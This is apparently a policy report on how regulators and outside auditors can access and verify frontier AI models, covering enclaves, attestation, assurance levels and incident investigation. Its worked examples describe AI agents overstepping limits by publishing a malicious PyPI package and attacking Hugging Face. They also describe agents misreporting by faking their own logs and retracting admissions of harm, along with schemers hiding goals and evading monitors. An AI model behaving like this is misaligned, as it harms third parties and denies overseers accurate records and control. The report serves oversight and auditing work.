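A developer doesn't have to offer every auditor the same access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) suggest matching security measures to the risks of each kind of access. Their report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and uses the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. The table gives some of the report's risk ratings.

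| What the auditor can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Read the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High |

The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative. They still show that limiting an auditor to queries doesn't remove the risk, because someone can use queries to find ways round a model's safeguards or to train an imitation of the model on its answers.

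Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves, and environments from which nobody can export data, mainly to prevent theft. They also suggest recording each session and screening the auditor's staff for that purpose. For other risks, they propose simpler measures, such as multifactor authentication and passwords that expire automatically. They rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest access overall, partly because an attacker could plant a hidden fault that affected every user. That danger largely disappears if the auditor changes only a temporary copy in an enclave. The auditor might still get harmful answers from the copy after removing its safeguards, so the developer might want the enclave to release only scores.

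The framework doesn't cover access by government regulators, so it doesn't settle what the European Commission should receive. It is also mostly about protecting developers, so an auditor who wants to keep her questions secret would need to negotiate that separately. This focus on developers may reflect the project's research question more than Google's support for the project.

### What attestation proves

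A valid attestation proves that a particular program ran in a genuine enclave, provided the enclave's hardware and software are sound. If the enclave also hashed the weights and the questions, the auditor can prove which model the program ran and what she asked it. Bicakci (2026) writes in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision."

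Bicakci's proposal is for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. For each application, an enclave would sign a dated record that links the original document, the scoring rules, the version of the model and the result. If the lender in the earlier example, which rents a frontier model, kept similar records and a refused applicant complained two years later, it could prove which version had assessed her and exactly what input that version had received. Testing the decision again would still require someone to have kept the old version.

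An attested test doesn't prove that the public uses the model the auditor tested. A developer could put a well-behaved model in the enclave and sell a different one, and the attestation would still be valid. *Double Blind Evals* describes no check that links the weights AVERI tested to the version of Gemini that customers use.

Schnabl and colleagues have designed a way to close this gap. After an audit, the enclave publishes a signed record in a public log, linking the hash of the weights to the hash of the test and its result. The developer then serves its customers from enclaves too. Each enclave compares the weights it receives with the log and stops if they don't match. With every answer, the customer gets a signed statement linking the model, question, answer and audit result, which anyone can check against the log.

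This would be a large change for a developer that now runs its models on ordinary servers, even if the slowdown were small. The hash would also have to cover more than the weights, because a new system prompt or filter can change how a chatbot behaves while its weights stay the same. Each time the developer updated the model, it would need a new audit or a good reason to think the old one still applied.

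The design also has a loophole. Because some enclaves can't hold a full-size model, Schnabl and colleagues would let a developer submit a compressed copy for the audit, with an attestation proving that it came from the original. The attestation doesn't prove that the copy behaves in the same way, and their own compressed model was noticeably less accurate than the original. The difference might not matter for a general benchmark, but it could determine whether the auditor finds a fault that appears only in rare circumstances.

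Attestation can't prove that an explanation is true. If a tool that turns activations into prose runs in an enclave, attestation shows that the tool produced the description, but the description may still be false. An enclave also can't stop a model from recognising a test, because the model still sees the questions that the enclave hides from the developer. To test an explanation, the auditor still has to change something, such as an applicant's address or an internal feature, and see whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Attestation would then let a court rely on the results without having to trust either side, but the court would still have to decide whether the test was fair.

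## What should a regulator ask for, and what must the auditor receive?

A regulator should usually ask a developer for a limited claim about one behaviour, stating which inputs it covers and how often it may be wrong, and ensure an auditor can test it. After an incident, the auditor also needs complete logs, the exact version of the model and the ability to rerun it with details changed. The auditor rarely needs to take away a copy of the weights.

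### Three tests for a demand

A demand is worth making if the developer can meet it, an auditor can check the result, and the result answers the regulator's question. The table gives this report's own judgement of six demands against these tests.

| Demand | Can the developer produce it? | Can an auditor check it? | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete account of the mechanism | Not for a frontier model | No | Far more than most regulators need to know |
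| Reasons for one decision | Yes | Partly, by changing the input and rerunning the model | Why one person got one result |
| A limited claim with an input range and error rate | Yes, for many behaviours | Yes, with enough queries | How often a named behaviour occurs |
| A safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence | Yes | Only if she sees the evidence | Whether a model is safe enough for a stated use |
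| The right to rerun the developer's tests | Yes | Yes, since the rerun is the check | Whether the developer reported its results accurately |
| Continuing access | Yes, at a cost | Yes, if the developer can't choose what she sees | Whether earlier findings still hold |

If a regulator ordered a developer to explain a whole frontier model, the developer would have to send an incomplete explanation, and the auditor couldn't tell what was missing.

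A lender can send an applicant a letter giving the reasons for its decision, and an auditor can test those reasons on altered applications. But a regulator who suspects discrimination learns little from collecting these letters, because every one of them can look sound while the lender breaks the law (the "bouncer problem").

An older paper, *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, argued that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to hold an automated decision-maker to account. It proposed that an organisation use cryptography to commit to its decision rule in advance, then later prove that it applied the same rule to everyone without revealing the rule. This check doesn't depend on judging the reasons for a decision. One example was the US visa lottery, where applicants mainly want to know that nobody rigged the draw.

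For a lender that rents a frontier model, the fixed procedure would have to include the model version, the written instructions and the settings that control random choices. Proof that the lender followed this procedure would rule out a special rule for one applicant. It wouldn't show that the procedure was fair, because a lender could consistently refuse everyone from one district.

### Writing a limited claim

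Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the lender's model treats people differently because of where they live. The lender might claim that changing only the address on a complete loan application changes the model's recommendation in at most one case in 200, for applicants earning €15,000 to €100,000 a year.

If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, an auditor can test this with 600 applications drawn at random from that range. If the answer would change for more than one application in 200, she has at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing a change. The test takes 1,200 queries, two for each application, which even a small company can answer. If the model's answers vary between runs, she has to compare refusal rates, which takes many more queries.

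Rao recommended that rules on explanation set both a maximum length and a maximum error. The length limit is easy to meet here because the claim fits in a sentence, but an explanation can meet a limit on average error and still often be wrong about a small group. If 2 per cent of applicants live in one district, an explanation could be wrong about half of them, right about everyone else, and have an overall error of only 1 per cent. The regulator should therefore set a maximum error for each group it cares about.

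The regulator should also set the range of inputs the claim covers, because a developer could otherwise narrow it until the claim was true but useless. The claim should name one version of the model and lapse when the developer changes the model.

A claim like this gives little information about the risk from attackers who search for rare failures, or from a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. Developers usually address those risks with a broader argument.

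### Safety cases and reruns

A safety case might argue that a model can't cause a certain kind of harm, or that it could but the developer's safeguards would stop it. Anthropic's risk reports are close to this, and METR's reviews of them show that outsiders can tell a good argument from a weak one. METR didn't accept Anthropic's argument about models automating research. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the evidence in a separate report, on Claude Opus 4.6, as generally clear, but says more analysis would have helped in places.

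Safety cases could easily become paperwork that satisfies a rule without informing anyone, because the developer writes the argument and picks the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of AVERI, warns that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". It recommends that auditors define their own measures instead of only confirming the ones a company has chosen. It also recommends a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States. A regulator could also require the developer to state in advance which test results would invalidate its argument.

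An auditor needs the right to change the developer's tests as well as rerun them. Rerunning a sample is a good way to catch cherry-picked results, but it misses whatever the tests overlook. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. An auditor could have rerun all of the company's tests, matched every score and still missed the fault in Mythos 5.

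### How much confidence an audit justifies

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far people can rely on an auditor's conclusion about a company. They are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what the auditor receives.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What the auditor can detect | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
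| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with the chain of thought visible and filters switched off | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, safety cases and staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice | Early to mid-2026 |
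| AAL-3, high | Years | White-box access to all models, plus training data and internal messages about safety | Subtler errors, including undisclosed training | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Deliberate deception | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art. This partly answers the objection that audits would burden smaller developers, since the companies with the most capable models would bear most of the cost.

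The levels are most useful for making an auditor state what she hasn't ruled out. At AAL-1 she takes most of the company's statements at face value and can't detect intentional concealment. If a three-week audit finds no dangerous hacking ability, readers should know that the model might still have one that takes more skill to draw out.

The levels are less suitable for a regulator with one specific question, because they are meant for assessing a whole company, and time and depth of access increase together. An inquiry into a single incident may need white-box access for only a few weeks.

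The case for continuing access is stronger at every level, because a finding can go out of date within days when a developer changes its model or the software around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests automated monitoring for things that change quickly, a new review after a major release or serious incident, and findings that lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. For most questions, letting findings expire automatically would cost much less than keeping an audit team at every company.

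There may be too few auditors for anything more ambitious. In August 2025 the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), said that few outside organisations could conduct rigorous, secure assessments and that the lack of technical standards could make the assessments inconsistent. Regulators could train and accredit more auditors, but for now they should probably save the experienced ones for questions that need deep access and leave address tests to people with ordinary statistical training.

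### Equal access for insiders and outsiders

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) sets out a minimum for evaluators who look for deception or attempts to escape human control. They should get:

- the raw chain of thought
- permission to train the model further
- versions of the model with fewer safety measures, because safety training can suppress a tendency without removing it
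- the relevant tools
- activations.

If a developer can steer its model to make it less aware of being tested, Apollo wants outsiders to have an equivalent way of doing so. More generally, it proposes that outside evaluators get any kind of access the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it or that something else works as well.

Under a parity rule, a regulator doesn't have to keep up with every new technique, and smaller developers don't have to build expensive tools for outsiders that they don't use themselves. But a developer could avoid sharing a technique by not using it, and one that barely tests its models would have to give auditors almost nothing. Parity therefore works best alongside a fixed minimum such as Apollo's list.

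The list also omits control over the prompt format and the start of the model's reply, although this control helped a great deal in AuditBench. A regulator should add it, since a developer can provide it with very little effort.

Nothing on the list requires an auditor to hold the weights, which limits the risk of theft but doesn't remove it. Someone who stole an auditor's credentials might gain access to a version of the model without safeguards. METR described the two attacks on its own systems in 2026 as near-misses. But *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that at least two frontier companies have had secrets about their AI research stolen, so refusing access to auditors doesn't make a model safe from theft. Temporary accounts and isolated machines would be a more proportionate response than refusal.

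### Looking at how training went

Tests of a finished model may come too late to find some faults, according to Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). The paper is about scheming, in which a model pursues goals of its own and hides them from its developer. A finished model can avoid detection if it is careful about when it schemes and people can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict it. Apollo is very uncertain but thinks it likely that the same model would be clumsier earlier in training, or its reasoning easier to understand.

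Apollo proposes that outsiders examine training in three ways. The easiest is to test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. The developer can run the auditor's tests itself and return the transcripts, and Apollo thinks companies should try this right away. Auditors could also inspect the training data, including the example conversations, the practice tasks and the scores used to reward the model. Finally, they could read the developer's record of what it noticed during training and what it changed in response.

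The process review is meant to catch a fault that no single document would reveal. Suppose a company keeps finding alarming reasoning in a model, and each time trains it on examples of nicer reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough rounds the company may have taught the model to hide such reasoning. The finished model will look good whether the reasoning is gone or only hidden.

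The main objection is trade secrets. As with enclaves, limiting how much data leaves protects large secrets such as training data, but not those that fit in a sentence, such as an unpublished training method. Apollo notes that confidentiality agreements are the usual protection for these. Auditors could also begin with an old training run whose secrets matter less, or with only the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

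Apollo doesn't expect these assessments to delay releases, because auditors can do them while training continues. That is probably right, but the developer's staff would have to prepare the records while also training the model.

Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the idea. It acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in real use, and that even with perfect access it isn't clear how to test for one. A regulator could require developers to keep checkpoints and a record of training decisions and show them to an auditor, but it couldn't yet set a sensible pass mark.

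### From the question to the materials

The table lists the minimum an auditor would need to answer each of five common questions. It is this report's own analysis, based on the experiments and audits described in earlier sections.

| Question | What to demand | Minimum materials for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this person get this decision? | Reasons that hold up when someone changes the input | The exact input, instructions, output and model version, and enough queries to compare rates |
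| Can the model do something dangerous? | A measured level of ability, with the effort made to draw it out | A version without filters or safety training, permission to train it on the task, and the developer's own results |
| Does it have a hidden tendency? | Rates of the behaviour in situations the auditor chooses | Control over the prompt format and start of replies, the full chain of thought and the ability to edit it, and activations she can read and change |
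| What caused an incident? | Named causes, with the effect of changing each one | Complete logs, the exact model version, the test setup, reruns, and relevant training records |
| Is the tested model the one people use? | A commitment to the weights, instructions and filters | Hashes of all three, and attestations or proofs for a random sample of live answers |

The organisation that made the decision, such as the lender, usually has to supply the materials for the first question, and the developer needs to keep the old model version available.

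If a developer can't yet provide attestations or proofs for the last question, an auditor can use a less demanding check, such as the statistical signatures that *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests. For example, the auditor could send many identical prompts to the tested model and the public one and compare how often each gives a particular answer. A large difference would reveal a substitution, but a developer that had changed only the model's rare behaviours would probably pass.

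### A worked demand: the Mythos 5 incident

Suppose a regulator is investigating how Claude Mythos 5 came to publish a malicious package on PyPI. The demand and analysis below are this report's own.

If the regulator simply asked why the model did it, Anthropic's July answer would have been a full reply: the model thought it was in a simulation. A better demand would be:

> For the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a package on PyPI, state which features of its instructions, environment and earlier actions made this more or less likely, by how much, and how many reruns you used to estimate each effect. List the other explanations you considered and the evidence against each. Identify any training decisions you believe contributed. Keep the model and all related records until the investigation ends.

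A developer can meet this demand, since Anthropic published much of the answer voluntarily in September. An auditor can check the rates by repeating the reruns. The answer is useful because different causes call for different remedies. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough, but if it meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way round the filter.

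At least three explanations of the PyPI incident are worth testing against each other.

| Explanation | What an auditor would expect | What Anthropic found | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Better evidence that the internet is real makes harmful actions less common | Better evidence changed what the model wrote but hardly changed what it did | Repair the test environment |
| Biased reasoning | The model explains away everything except unmistakable evidence, while a fresh copy reads the same evidence correctly | Fresh copies judged 79 per cent of the evidence to be real; the model had clearly done so in about 1 per cent of cases | Change the training |
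| Knowing deception | A plain statement that the target is real makes little difference, because the model already knows | A plain statement stopped the upload by its original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do it | Rely less on the chain of thought and more on containment |

Biased reasoning fits best, but the comparison between 79 and 1 per cent isn't quite fair. Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly whether the evidence looked real, but nobody asked the model during the incident, and in 27 per cent of cases its reasoning didn't address the question. An auditor should ask the model the same question with and without the earlier transcript, so that only the context differs.

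Deception is also harder to rule out than the table suggests. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions, but in 27 per cent when researchers framed the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When they asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time. Anthropic found no sign that the model was aware of misleading anyone, but an auditor would want to try more versions of these questions.

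To confirm or reject the company's account, she would need:

- **Complete logs**, including those of runs where nothing seemed to go wrong. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. The company found the fourth incident only in August, while it was gathering transcripts for METR, and then searched about 481 million. The logs can stay on its servers if the auditor can search them freely and take away short extracts.
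- **The exact model version**, in working order. The weights can stay with Anthropic or go into a secure enclave.
- **The test setup**, meaning the prompts, software and network settings. The outside partner that built the tests may hold some of this, so the regulator should send it a demand too. A copy could leave the premises once someone had removed any live passwords.
- **Reruns with the cues changed.** To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that a cue had cut the rate of out-of-scope actions from 45 to 25 per cent, the auditor would need about 90 reruns of each version. Noticing a fall to 40 per cent would take about 1,500. She can do this remotely on Anthropic's machines.
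- **Activations**, but only if the regulator wants to know whether the model recognised the real internet without writing so. The auditor should also run the same tools on transcripts from true simulations, to learn how often they report "real" by mistake. The activations can stay on the premises and she can take away the rates.
- **Training information**, especially the comparison between the two versions of Mythos 5 and the record of why the company chose one. This contains secrets that fit in a sentence, so she should read it on the premises under a confidentiality agreement.

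METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why the logs and the model version matter. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI. METR first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196.

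Even complete logs can be wrong. The agents had experimented with faking their own records, and over 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands that differed from what an agent had run. METR found only small, obvious fakes, but it couldn't rule out better ones. An auditor should therefore compare a model's logs with records the model couldn't have altered, such as PyPI's own records in the Mythos 5 case.

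METR also couldn't query the internal model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant METR could read what the model had written but couldn't rerun it to find out what had caused the attack. A regulator's order to preserve a model should allow the developer to restrict access to it, as long as an auditor can still run it in isolation.

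The scale of such an inquiry is a problem. METR used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits in those six days and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. The model made mistakes, and copies of it had taken part in the attack, so METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled it. A regulator could hardly expect a small developer to pay for this, but investigating an incident that involves a single agent, like the one with Mythos 5, should cost far less.

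Anthropic has agreed to let METR independently investigate its four incidents. The investigation will initially last eight weeks, and METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR will probably find the claims about training the hardest to check. Anthropic found biased reasoning in transcripts from its training runs, but such reasoning didn't become more common as training went on. An auditor might confirm how the model reasoned during an incident and still have to report that nobody knows why it learned to reason that way.
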